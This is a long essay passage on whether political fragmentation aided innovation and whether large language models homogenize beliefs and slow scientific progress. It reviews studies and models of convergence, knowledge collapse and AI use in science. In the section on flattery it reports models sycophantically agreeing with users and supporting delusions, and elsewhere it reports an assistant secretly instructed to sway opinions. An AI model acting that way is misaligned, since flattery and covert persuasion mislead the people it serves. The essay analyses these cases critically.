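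Italy's history suggests that political borders alone may not protect dissent. Italy was divided into several independent states, and the Church had some difficulty enforcing its bans outside its own territory. But Blasutto and de la Croix cite recent estimates by Becker and colleagues suggesting that censorship reached further than historians had thought. An author who moved from one Italian state to another might therefore have faced the same list of forbidden books.

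### Cutting science apart and joining it together

The First World War separated scientific communities that had been reading one another's work. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and the other Central Powers. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) found that after 1914 scientists cited recent research from abroad less often, and that the titles of papers from the two sides became less similar.

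The war harmed research in many ways, so a general decline wouldn't show that isolation was the cause. Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had relied on the best foreign research with scientists who had relied on the best research from their own country. The first group's productivity fell relative to the second's. They published fewer papers in top journals, produced less research that earned Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific words, including words that later appeared in patents. The loss was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as for those who had relied on the top 3%.

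The two sides' research therefore diverged, while the scientists who had depended on foreign work became less inventive. This is good evidence that cutting people off from the best work elsewhere does harm. It is weaker evidence against partial connectivity, because these scientists had built their careers on foreign research and then suddenly lost access to it. A community that had always worked apart might have developed strengths of its own. The comparison would also miss any benefit of separation that both groups shared, such as an approach whose value became clear only after decades.

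During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians worked largely apart from their Western colleagues. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of them emigrated, and about 30% of those emigrants settled in the United States, according to the NBER's summary of the research (2012). If joining two separate communities produces a burst of new combinations of ideas, as it did in the remedy game, American mathematics should have gained a great deal.

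Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), looked for such a gain in data on publications, citations and jobs. They found that Americans whose research overlapped with the Soviets' became less productive, more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write an exceptionally influential paper. The newcomers' work made up for this loss, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that it greatly increased the total output of American mathematics.

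The most likely explanation is competition for jobs and journal space, which didn't expand as quickly as the supply of good mathematicians. If so, the result is better evidence about the academic job market than about the value of combining ideas. An American could have learned a useful Soviet technique and still lost a job to the person who taught it. Publication counts might also miss some benefits, such as better ideas in a similar number of papers. Even so, the result counts against expecting a large, rapid gain from contact between separate communities.

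The two studies are compatible. The war cut off access to foreign ideas, while the Soviet collapse brought in both foreign ideas and people who needed jobs. Scientists may benefit from reading the best foreign work and still be worse off when the people who produced it arrive and compete with them for positions.

### Rivalry without war

Competition between states caused terrible suffering. The French religious wars and the Thirty Years War devastated prosperous regions, and soldiers spread disease. In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) estimated that between 1500 and 2000 Europe had only 60 to 70 years without a conflict that killed more than 1,000 people. Scheidel also emphasised this suffering in an interview with Stanford News (2019). Empire didn't guarantee peace either. Koyama notes that wars were more frequent in Europe than in China, but the most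 destructive wars before modern times took place in China.

Mokyr calls political fragmentation a "knife-edge problem". Rivalry can speed up science, as it did in the United States after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, but it can also lead to a disaster like the outbreak of war in August 1914. War can destroy the scholarly community that, in his theory, made fragmentation useful. After 1914, Europe still had many rival states, but scientists there lost access to foreign research.

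Some of the benefits might be available without hostile states. Mokyr lists four conditions for innovation:

- rewards for original thinkers, who must be safe to challenge accepted views
- an open market for ideas that no single organisation dominates
- freedom to move
- a government that is neither too controlling nor too absent

One country can meet many of these conditions. The United States did so with universities, hospitals and companies that competed for talented people from around the world. But those employers all depend on the same immigration policy. Mokyr expects scientists to go elsewhere if a country becomes less welcoming, but they can do that only if another country has jobs for them and will let them in.

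## Whether LLMs draw communities towards the same beliefs

Several writers have concluded that LLMs will bring people's beliefs closer together, and some of them welcome this. Scholars in early modern Europe read many of the same books, but they learned how to judge them from different teachers and worked for different patrons. People who ask the same chatbot about a new theory all get both a summary and a judgement of it from one source.

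### Converging and diverging media

The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, distinguishes between communication technologies that make people's views of reality diverge and those that make them converge. The printing press made them diverge by helping Protestants reach far more people than earlier heretics had, and by letting readers compare texts and notice contradictions. Matthews thinks social media also makes people's views diverge, because it shows each user a different selection of posts.

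His main example of a converging medium is American television news from the 1950s to the 1990s. Most of it came from three networks, and in the mid-1960s, 90% of the television sets in use at dinner time were tuned to their newscasts. With so few competitors, no network gained much by being different, and all three relied heavily on official sources. Americans had a shared picture of events, but it was limited. In 1961 the head of CBS fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in Alabama. A few years later, after the national mood had changed, Smith's views were acceptable on air.

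Matthews thinks LLMs resemble network television. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok, which Elon Musk's company built, answered that she had not. Many of the conservatives in the discussion disliked the answer, but Matthews reports that the main rival models gave similar ones.

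The philosopher Dan Williams makes a related central claim in his March 2026 essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, that LLMs are "a technocratising force" which returns influence to experts after social media had taken it away (quoted in Roper 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). Williams reasons that AI companies want to sell expert-level advice to everyone, so partisan or false answers would make their product worse and could damage their reputation or get them sued.

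Both writers see benefits in this. Matthews hopes that LLMs can check facts on a large scale and give citizens more common ground. Williams thinks they can explain expert opinion patiently and without condescension. He compares them to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago to assemble facts for the public. But according to the news site Hvylya, he grants that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong", and that LLMs "might reduce epistemic diversity in broader society".

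Roper objects that LLMs have gatekeepers too, and that AI companies care less than newspapers do about challenging the powerful. If owners shaped the answers to suit themselves, people might still come to agree, but with the owners rather than with experts. Williams's argument therefore depends on companies continuing to earn more from accuracy than from influence.

In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, the *Financial Times* columnist John Burn-Murdoch tested the political part of the thesis with tens of thousands of survey responses about policy and society. He found that the most widely used chatbots differ subtly, but all nudge people away from the most extreme positions. This supports Williams, although the effect may not outlast the conversation, and people with moderate views can still disagree about a great deal.

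### How one model could influence many communities

The first reason to expect similar beliefs is that LLMs are trained in similar ways. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) attributes homogenization both to the text that models share and to the way they learn, because predicting the next word favours common continuations over rare ones. Post-training, in which developers adjust a model to suit its users, can narrow the answers further.

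*Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) compared models before and after post-training. The models came from eight families, including Llama from the United States, Mistral from France and Qwen from China. The study asked each model for a solution to climate change, using 64 wordings 50 times each, and sorted the answers into 48 topics. After post-training, the models mentioned a narrower range of solutions. They brought up renewable energy much more often, and changes to politics or the economic system less often.

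The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high for the large post-trained models as for small models without post-training. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a small model mentioned renewable energy in 10% of its answers, its odds would be $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.11$. A large post-trained model's odds would then be about 5, which means it would mention renewable energy in 83% of its answers.

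Some of this change may come from post-training making the models better at following instructions. The prompts asked for the "best" or "most promising" concrete solution in a single sentence, and a wind farm fits that request better than a social transformation. But post-training also narrowed the answers about poverty and homelessness, where universal basic income became more common and reforming landlords' practices became rarer. Neither is a technology, so a preference for technical answers can't explain the whole effect.

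Similar models would have little influence if everyone used them differently. Matthews cites an internal OpenAI study which found that about half of ChatGPT use is asking for information rather than getting a task done. He argues that a model behaves much the same way for all users until they add some context, and few people add much. Even then, the answers only have influence if users accept or repeat them, and Matthews acknowledges that asking a chatbot a question doesn't mean deferring to it.

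Sourati and colleagues describe how the effect could build on itself. People pick up common phrases and ideas from a model, other people read what they write, and those phrases and ideas become even more common. Even small, isolated groups normally produce some variety because their members have different experiences. A system that everybody uses could supply an answer before that variety develops.

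The effect also depends on whether people converge on facts, values or ways of writing. The breeders and ecologists in the wheat example might agree on a fact, such as how much the fungus reduces harvests, but still disagree about values, such as whether this year's harvest is more important than the condition of the soil in ten years. Or they might keep all their disagreements and write grant proposals that sound the same. Agreement about facts is useful if what people agree on is true. For those who want rival communities, losing the disagreement about values would probably be the most serious change, because the two schools would then judge every experiment by the same standard.

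### How similar the models' answers are

In a well-known test of whether different models answer alike, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed just two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, along with many rarer images. These shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. In another set of answers, which Jiang's team had collected from 43 open models, 90.2% used a river and only 3.3% used weaving. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore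 reject the description of two clusters. This correction matters little to whether communities will converge, because four in five answers from three competing companies' models still used the same image.

Schaeffer and colleagues' other criticisms are more important. Jiang and colleagues scored how close two answers were in meaning and treated pairs above 0.8 as showing convergence. They compared these with pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which typically scored only about 0.11. But two answers to the same question will share a topic and some vocabulary even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8 despite expressing different ideas. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and vocabulary do not explain all of the similarity.

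Answers about time were also among the least varied across the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. The original study had no human answers for comparison, and people asked to invent a metaphor for time may well choose a river too.

Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same verbal creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people, according to *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026). On most exercises, individual models did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but the answers from different models were much more alike than the answers from different people. A team that consults several chatbots may therefore get less variety than it would by asking several colleagues.

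*IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on design problems using 25 prompts, many of which used established methods for escaping familiar ideas. Simple prompts could make the models' solutions more original, but the solutions still resembled one another.

These tests mostly concern ideas and images. A study led from the University of Copenhagen examined claims about the world, which are closer to beliefs. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and K-pop, using 200 prompts for each topic. They divided the 1.7 million answers into about 70 million claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. They then calculated diversity as

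$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of claims in group $i$. Suppose a model makes only two claims about wheat disease, one favouring breeding and the other favouring soil treatment. If it makes them equally often, $D$ is 2. If it makes the breeding claim 90% of the time, $D$ falls to about 1.4, even though the soil claim still appears occasionally.

For comparison, Wright and colleagues took the claims on up to 40 web pages from a Google search for each topic. These pages had an average diversity of 3,110, which was 18.7% higher than the 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. Wright and colleagues think the true gap is larger because the web sample was less complete than the models' answers.

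In the same study, newer models generally gave more varied answers than older ones, with Qwen as the main exception, so a lack of variety isn't a fixed property of LLMs. Giving a model web pages to draw on raised its average diversity from about 940 to about 1,600, but larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. On topics specific to a country, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language version for five of the eight countries tested. The researchers asked their questions in English, so people who ask in another language may get a different balance.

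The study measures how much variety is available to a whole population, not how much one person sees. Few people read 40 web pages about a topic or ask a chatbot about it in 200 ways. Someone who reads one web page may learn less about a disagreement than someone who reads one good answer from an LLM. The extra claims on web pages may also include more mistakes, which the measure counts the same way as neglected truths. GPT-5 came out in 2025, so its result may not hold for later models.

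### Writing and thinking with AI

If models suggest similar ideas, people who use them may produce similar work. In an early study, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that AI improved individuals' creative work but made it less varied as a whole. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, later combined 61 measurements from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. They found that AI made people's ideas and texts more alike, though the effect was small.

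*Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), a conference version of the analysis, gives the average effect as 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen score from the AI group would be higher than one from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

The effect was stronger when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, than when they listed unusual uses for a paperclip. This is a concern for innovation because most research and engineering consists of solving defined problems. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found some signs that people's ideas stayed more alike after they stopped using AI, and that the same thing happens outside laboratories. According to Dolan, both findings rest on small groups of studies and are tentative.

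Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha compared communities more directly, in an experiment where people in India and the United States wrote with AI suggestions. Liu (2026) reports in *AI与人*, a Chinese newspaper article, that the suggestions made writing more alike within both countries and made the Indians' phrasing sound more American. Descriptions of Indian traditions such as the festival of Diwali became generic. The writing converged between the groups as well as within them, and the Indians moved more than the Americans, as the ecologists might if an LLM had learned mostly from breeders. But people wrote these texts while seeing suggestions, and an Indian writer can accept a bland sentence about Diwali without celebrating it any differently.

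### Whether opinions change, and for how long

AI suggestions can also affect what people think. In research that Liu describes, experimenters secretly instructed a writing assistant to favour or oppose social media. The assistant influenced what people wrote, and their opinions still differed in surveys several weeks later, including on subjects such as the death penalty. Liu doesn't say how large the differences were.

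In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an LLM instructed to argue against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

These experiments show that LLMs can influence people, but they don't show that people will converge. Convergence also requires models to push different groups towards the same view, and in both experiments the experimenters chose what the model would argue for. If one group used an assistant that favoured social media and another used one that opposed it, their opinions would move apart.

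Drawing communities towards the same beliefs also requires enough people to consult LLMs on the same subject. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits, because most people pay little attention to political news and public opinion is hard to change for long. Election Analysis' *From chatbots to the ballotbox* cites a study in which 13% of eligible voters had used conversational AI for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 UK general election. If those conversations had moved every user by five points on a 100-point scale, the average voter would have moved by only 0.65 points. Chatbot use has grown since then, so the share is probably higher now.

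Findings about voters may also not apply to scientists or engineers. A wheat breeder may ask an LLM about her subject every day, which gives it many more chances to influence her than it has with someone who asks about politics once before an election. But she also knows her subject well and can check some of the answers against her own trials.

### Flattery, personal answers and rival models

LLMs could also push people apart. Developers train them partly on users' approval, and users often like hearing that they are right. This can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with its user or flatter them. If a breeder and an ecologist each ask whether the other school has misunderstood wheat disease, a sycophantic model might say yes to both, leaving each more confident.

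Matthews considers sycophancy the best reason to doubt his own prediction. In extreme cases, chatbots have supported users' delusions, and Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) cites an article on this "AI psychosis" as evidence against the thesis. Matthews expects such cases to remain a minority and to occur mostly after long conversations, and he thinks the threat of damages will push companies to prevent them. He isn't sure, though, and mild flattery may be harder to remove because it causes no obvious disaster and may keep customers coming back.

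Personalisation could have a similar effect, because a chatbot that knows its user is an ecologist might give her ecologists' arguments. Peter and colleagues cite research suggesting that personalised AI can create echo chambers with an even narrower range of views than its standard answers. Sourati and colleagues write that when models represent a group's opinions, they often reproduce only its average view, and sometimes outsiders' stereotypes of it. Personalised answers might therefore keep breeders and ecologists apart while making the members of each school more alike.

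Differences between companies and countries could also preserve some variety. In the climate study, four newer commercial models mentioned nuclear power and carbon pricing more often than the smaller open models did, though they mostly followed the same pattern on other topics. Sourati and colleagues note that translating a question can change a model's answer, but that the answers still don't reflect the range of opinion among speakers of that language.

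Companies or governments could deliberately build models with different opinions. Grok's answer about the shooting in Minneapolis shows that a model doesn't automatically take on its owner's politics, but that is a single case, and the experiment with the writing assistant shows how easily someone can give a model a slant. Rival slanted models would preserve disagreement, but perhaps not useful disagreement, because each community could lose access to evidence against its own position.

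Liu reports that a growing number of writers avoid words and sentence patterns that readers associate with AI. This could slow convergence in style, but it may not slow convergence in beliefs, because someone can completely reword a chatbot's paragraph and keep its argument.

The cognitive anthropologist Alberto Acerbi gives a broader reason to expect variety to survive. He points out that new cultures have kept emerging on a smaller scale during globalisation, even though some large-scale measures of variety, such as the number of languages, have fallen. Liu attributes this resilience to people's desire to be distinctive. This is encouraging, but the new cultures may not differ in the ways that matter most for innovation. For example, the world could have thousands of new online subcultures but only one accepted way to test a wheat treatment. Hanson would probably compare many of the new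 cultures to his *Star Trek* and *Star Wars* fans, who enjoy different stories but live in much the same way.

### Have communities merged?

Most studies of homogenization measure how similar people's work is overall, which can't show whether their communities have merged. Suppose that two breeders and two ecologists each rate the importance of soil treatment from 0 to 10. Before they start using an LLM, the breeders give it 1 and 3, and the ecologists give it 7 and 9. The table shows two ways their ratings could change:

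| | Breeders | Ecologists | Average difference between any two people | Gap between the schools' averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 and 3 | 7 and 9 | 4.67 | 6 |
| Each school becomes uniform | 2 and 2 | 8 and 8 | 4 | 6 |
| The schools move closer | 1 and 5 | 5 and 9 | 4 | 4 |

The average difference between people falls by the same amount in both cases, but in one the schools are as far apart as before, and in the other they have moved a third of the way towards each other. A study that reports only the overall fall doesn't show which of them happened. De Rooij and Biskjaer's result has this limitation because it concerns similarity among users rather than the distance between established groups.

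To show that communities were merging, researchers would have to follow groups that already disagreed, such as schools of scientists or religious communities. They could compare groups that adopted LLMs early with similar groups that adopted them later, and measure differences in facts, values and methods both within and between groups. They would also need to test people when they weren't using the model, in case those people had only borrowed its words. None of the studies described here does all of this. The experiment in India and the United States comes closest, but it measured writing rather than beliefs.

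There is good evidence that LLMs give similar answers and make people's work somewhat more alike, and some evidence that they can change individual opinions for weeks or months. Nobody has yet shown that they cause whole communities to share the same beliefs. This is only weak evidence that they won't, because ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and a scientific school passes on its standards slowly, as it trains students and appoints new professors. Breeders who trained before ChatGPT may use an LLM for years without changing their idea of a good field trial. Their students may be easier to influence, because they can ask an LLM what a good trial looks like before they have run one.

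## The case that a shared AI source would slow innovation

People who expect a shared AI source to slow innovation argue that similar advice leads people to try similar things, so some rival approaches lose their last supporters. They expect mistakes in the surviving approach to last longer, because nobody is testing the alternative, and inventors to have fewer distinct ideas to combine. Even communities that stay separate can lose most of the benefit of separation. The breeders and the ecologists could keep their own journals, students and standards, but if both ask the same LLM which trial to run next, they may run much the same trials.

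The LLM can cause this harm without giving bad advice. Suppose ten teams are choosing what to study, and each has a 20% chance of choosing soil treatment. If they decide separately, the chance that nobody studies soil treatment is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. If all ten follow one recommendation, which has the same 20% chance of being soil treatment, the chance rises to 80%. If six teams follow the recommendation and four decide for themselves, it is about 33%. On average, two teams choose soil treatment in all three cases, so someone who only counted papers on each topic over many years could miss the change.

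Scientists do ask for this kind of advice. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists exploring possible directions often asked the model to propose what to investigate. Those developing a specific question usually supplied the idea themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's messages, so choosing a topic was a smaller part of their use. All three researchers have ties to OpenAI. The scientists had joined an OpenAI plan for academics, so they may be keener users than most. But AI use is common elsewhere too, as nearly half of the more than 600 scientists surveyed for *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) use some form of AI every day. Neither study shows how often scientists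 act on a topic that a model suggests.

### Adding AI to Henrich's model

*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the argument by adding AI to Henrich's model of skill. In Henrich's model, $N$ people copy the most skilled among them, and their average skill changes by $-\alpha + \beta(\gamma + \ln N)$ per generation.

Zhong and colleagues assume that AI does two things. It reduces the copying loss $\alpha$ by a share $r_\alpha$, because learners get better help, and it reduces the spread of their results, $\beta$, by a share $r_\beta$, because they all get similar help. The change per generation becomes

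$$\Delta \bar{z}_{\text{AI}} = -\alpha(1 - r_\alpha) + \beta(1 - r_\beta)(\gamma + \ln N)$$

Subtracting the original formula leaves $r_\alpha \alpha - r_\beta \beta(\gamma + \ln N)$. AI therefore slows improvement when

$$r_\beta\, \beta(\gamma + \ln N) > r_\alpha\, \alpha$$

The left side is the progress people lose because the best learners are less exceptional. The right side is the skill they keep by copying more accurately. Only the left side grows with $N$, so the danger is greater in a larger community, which depends on brilliant learners that a small group rarely produces.

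The effect also depends on how people use AI. Someone who uses it as a complement asks for suggestions but does most of the work, which we can call light use. Someone who uses it as a substitute gives it a short instruction and presents most of what it produces, which is heavy use. In one of their comparisons, Zhong and colleagues assumed that light use cuts the copying loss by 20% and the spread by 5%, while heavy use cuts both by 50%. If we apply these shares to the net-makers from the earlier example, with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 1$, average skill changes by the following amounts per generation:

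| Number of learners | No AI | Light use | Heavy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.51 | +0.26 | −0.26 |
| 1,000 | +2.48 | +3.11 | +1.24 |
| 1,000,000 | +9.39 | +9.67 | +4.70 |

These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the quantities for a real craft. Heavy use halves both terms of the formula, so a community of fifty net-makers loses skill half as fast as it would without AI, and a community of a thousand gains skill half as fast. Light use is better than no AI at every size in the table, and with these numbers it would become worse than no AI only in a community of more than about 270 million learners. The model therefore gives a reason to avoid AI altogether only if AI reduces variety by a lot relative to how much it improves accuracy.

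Both the inequality and Zhong and colleagues' simulations show a larger slowdown in a larger population. One sentence in the supplement to their study says instead that larger populations can tolerate losing more variety, but this is true only in the sense that their skills keep improving.

The effect of AI also depends on the type of skill. Zhong and colleagues suggest that creative writing and advanced mathematics are both hard to copy, but that creative writing gives very varied results while beginners in mathematics tend to make the same mistakes. AI is more likely to help with a skill like mathematics, where there is less variety to lose. For example, if the spread among the thousand net-makers were 0.5 instead of 1, they would lose 1.26 per generation without AI and only 0.63 with heavy use.

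### Why heavy use would spread anyway

In the model, people take up heavy AI use even though it slows everyone's progress, because it helps the person who adopts it. The average net-maker ends up 4.4 below the master without AI, 3.5 below with light use, and only 2.2 below with heavy use. Heavy users still surpass the master about once in 150 attempts, as people without AI do, but by half as much on average. Most learners never surpass the master, so they notice only that their nets have improved. The smaller gains at the top hold back the next generation, which copies the single best net-maker.

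Each simulated person compares herself with another chosen at random, and is more likely to copy that person's use of AI if that person is more skilled. When Zhong and colleagues let people in one mixed population choose between no AI, light use and heavy use, heavy use displaced the other two. Changing the details of learning changed the speed but not the outcome. They also compared two populations of 1,000, using the shares in the table above. In one, a tenth of the people started as light users, and in the other, a tenth started as heavy users. The population that started with heavy users was ahead at first, but the one that started with light users overtook it after 18 generations.

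Boundaries between groups can reverse the result. In one simulation, Zhong and colleagues divided 1,000 people into three groups. One began without AI, one with a few light users and one with a few heavy users. People learned their craft within their own group. They compared their use of AI with that of someone in their group 85% of the time, and with that of someone from the whole population 15% of the time. Light use eventually spread to all three groups, but when the researchers removed the boundaries, heavy use took over. The boundaries had slowed heavy use long enough for the light users' group to pull ahead, and the other groups then copied its habits. This is cultural group selection by imitation, which doesn't require any group to collapse or be conquered.

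This result is uncertain, partly because the printed settings may contain a misprint. They have light and heavy use both reducing the copying loss by 20%, while light use reduces the spread by 40% and heavy use by 50%, which would leave heavy users with no advantage for others to copy. In a separate set of 100 runs, light use reduced the copying loss by 20% and the spread by 50%, and heavy use reduced them by 30% and 75%. In those runs, light use spread through the population only if people looked within their own group more than about 90% of the time.

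With the shares from those 100 runs, the thousand net-makers, who gain 2.5 per generation without AI, would lose 0.3 even with light use and 1.6 with heavy use. Strong boundaries would then prevent heavy use but leave people with light use, which is still harmful.

Boundaries also help only if the groups start with different habits. If a software company builds heavy AI use into a word processor, it changes the habits of every group at once, and no group is left to show the others what they are missing.

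Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks strong empirical support, and that researchers cite Henrich's original model more often than they test it. They also assume that everyone uses one general AI system whose effects never change. Their most important assumption is that AI makes learners' results more alike. The model shows what follows if it does, but not whether it does in a given field. The AI in the model also only helps people copy existing nets and never designs a better one.

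### Researchers who consult the same AI

Henrich's model has no dead ends, so it can't show a community getting stuck on a mediocre design. *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with the rugged landscapes that Lazer and Friedman used. A hundred simulated researchers each make 20 yes-or-no choices about their beliefs, tools and methods, and the value of each choice depends on five others. In each round, a researcher has a 25% chance of learning from a colleague. Otherwise she changes one choice at random and sees whether it helps.

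O'Brien and colleagues then gave the researchers an AI that could recommend changes to four of the 20 choices, and tested two versions of it. The shared AI recommended the four choices made by one of the most successful researchers, regardless of who asked. The personalised AI tested all 16 combinations of the four choices with the researcher's other methods and recommended the best. In both versions, researchers accepted a recommendation only if it improved their results.

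In the first set of simulations, researchers sometimes consulted the AI instead of learning from a colleague. The shared AI helped at first, but the community soon settled on a worse solution than it could have found. Its members' methods also became alike faster than in a community without AI. Critics of a shared source predict this loss of transient diversity. In the second set, researchers consulted the AI when they would otherwise have run their own experiments, and the shared AI always gave the worst results.

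Personalisation had mixed effects:

| | AI replaces some learning from colleagues | AI replaces some experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers consult it 25% of the time | Personalised AI does best | Personalised AI does best, just ahead of a mixed community |
| Researchers consult it 75% of the time | A mixed community does best | A mixed community does best, followed by no AI, then personalised AI |

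In the mixed community, only half of the researchers had the personalised AI. That half made large gains early, and the other half kept experimenting after the AI had stopped producing useful suggestions. Everyone benefited because the two halves could learn from each other. Wu found something similar when some people copied the best solution they could see and others copied any solution better than their own.

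The second column of the table supports the argument about variety less than it seems to, because much of the slowdown came from wasted time. Researchers experimented in 75% of rounds without AI, but in only 19% when they consulted the AI three times out of four. In later rounds the AI seldom offered an improvement, and a researcher who consulted it without getting one lost her turn. O'Brien and colleagues note that rejecting the AI's suggestions preserved some variety. A real scientist can dismiss a useless suggestion in a minute and still run her experiment the same day.

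When each choice depended on ten others instead of five, consulting the personalised AI more often became helpful. This result is awkward for critics of AI, because advocates of separation usually expect variety to matter most on such rugged landscapes. O'Brien and colleagues think that changing one thing at a time works badly there, so an AI that can test four changes together stays useful for longer.

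The personalised AI in this model also works out which methods fit with the rest of a researcher's work, which a chatbot's memory of its user does not do. A chatbot that gives ecologists the usual ecologists' arguments would be closer to a separate shared AI for each school of thought.

### Feedback between people and models

LLMs learn from what people write, so a loss of variety could lead to further loss. Andrew Peterson named this process in *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse* (2025). Adhikari (2026) explains in *Doom Researching* that people who rely on LLMs mostly encounter common ideas, and their writing reflects this. Developers then train new models on that writing, so each cycle leaves fewer unusual ideas in circulation.

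A made-up example shows how fast this could happen, and what could stop it. Suppose that 60% of writing about wheat disease favours breeding and 40% favours soil treatment, so the odds are 1.5 to 1. Each new model exaggerates the majority view by squaring the odds, and so gives answers in favour of breeding 69% of the time. In one version, everyone writes what the model tells them. In the other, half of all new writing comes from field trials, which continue to favour breeding 60% of the time. The share of writing in favour of breeding changes as follows:

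| | Start | After one model | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the model | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |
| Half of new writing comes from field trials | 60% | 65% | 68% | 71% |

In the first version, the soil approach almost disappears within three models. In the second, the more common approach rises to a 75% share and stays there. The soil approach loses more than a third of its original share, but ecologists still publish about it. Whether the process ends in collapse therefore depends on how much people keep learning from sources other than the model and how strongly each model exaggerates common views.

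In *The lock-in hypothesis* (2025), Qiu, He and colleagues looked for this feedback in records of how people used OpenAI's GPT models. According to Adhikari, they found sudden, lasting falls in diversity after OpenAI released new versions. They describe this as partial support because diversity rose in some periods. A new version can also attract different users or lead existing users to ask for different things, so we can't tell how much of the change came from people learning the model's ideas without separating these effects.

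The feedback would be stronger if people kept the model's ideas when they worked without it, and there is some evidence that they do. In *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), 61 students did creative tasks, such as listing new uses for a pen. The 31 who used ChatGPT for five days had more original and more useful ideas than the others, but this advantage disappeared when they lost access. A month later, when everyone listed uses for a sponge without help, the former users' answers were still more alike, with an average similarity of 0.39 compared with 0.33. On the first day, before anyone had used ChatGPT, the two groups had scored 0.35 and 0.36. Losing the benefit while keeping the similarity would be worrying in a laboratory, but this was a small experiment with one short task at the end, and a scientist's training lasts much longer than five days.

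### Narrower topics in research that uses AI

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; later published in *Nature*) is the largest study of AI and the range of scientific research. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Hao and colleagues trained a language model to recognise from a paper's title or abstract whether the research had used AI, and checked its classifications against those of human experts. The model identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

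To measure the range of topics, they converted each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They took random batches of papers and measured how much of the space each batch covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less than batches of other papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the 200-plus smaller fields.

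In their abstract, Hao and colleagues describe this as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study, but their comparison doesn't support so strong a claim. They compared AI papers with other papers, rather than science before and after AI. AI papers can cover a narrower range of topics than other papers without narrowing science as a whole. Since fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, science could even have become broader over the same period. The result would be more worrying if AI papers replaced other work, as they might if AI became standard in every laboratory.

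Most of these papers also used a different kind of AI. The most common methods were tools for finding patterns in data, such as support vector machines and the neural networks that classify images. A biologist might use one of these to count cells, but not to decide what to study. LLMs appear only at the end of the period, and Hao and colleagues call their results for those years preliminary. They found that research using AI concentrated where data were plentiful, and that neither funding nor the earlier impact of a topic explained the pattern. They expect scientists to neglect some questions, including those about the origins of natural phenomena, for which data are scarce. This concentration is separate from the effect of a shared model, and would make research more alike even if every laboratory built its own.

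Individual scientists had good reasons to use AI. Those who did published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and led their first project more than a year earlier. Successful scientists may adopt new tools sooner, which would explain some of the difference, but the advantage in papers and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers. As with the heavy users in Zhong's model, a practice can spread because it helps the people who adopt it, regardless of its effect on the group.

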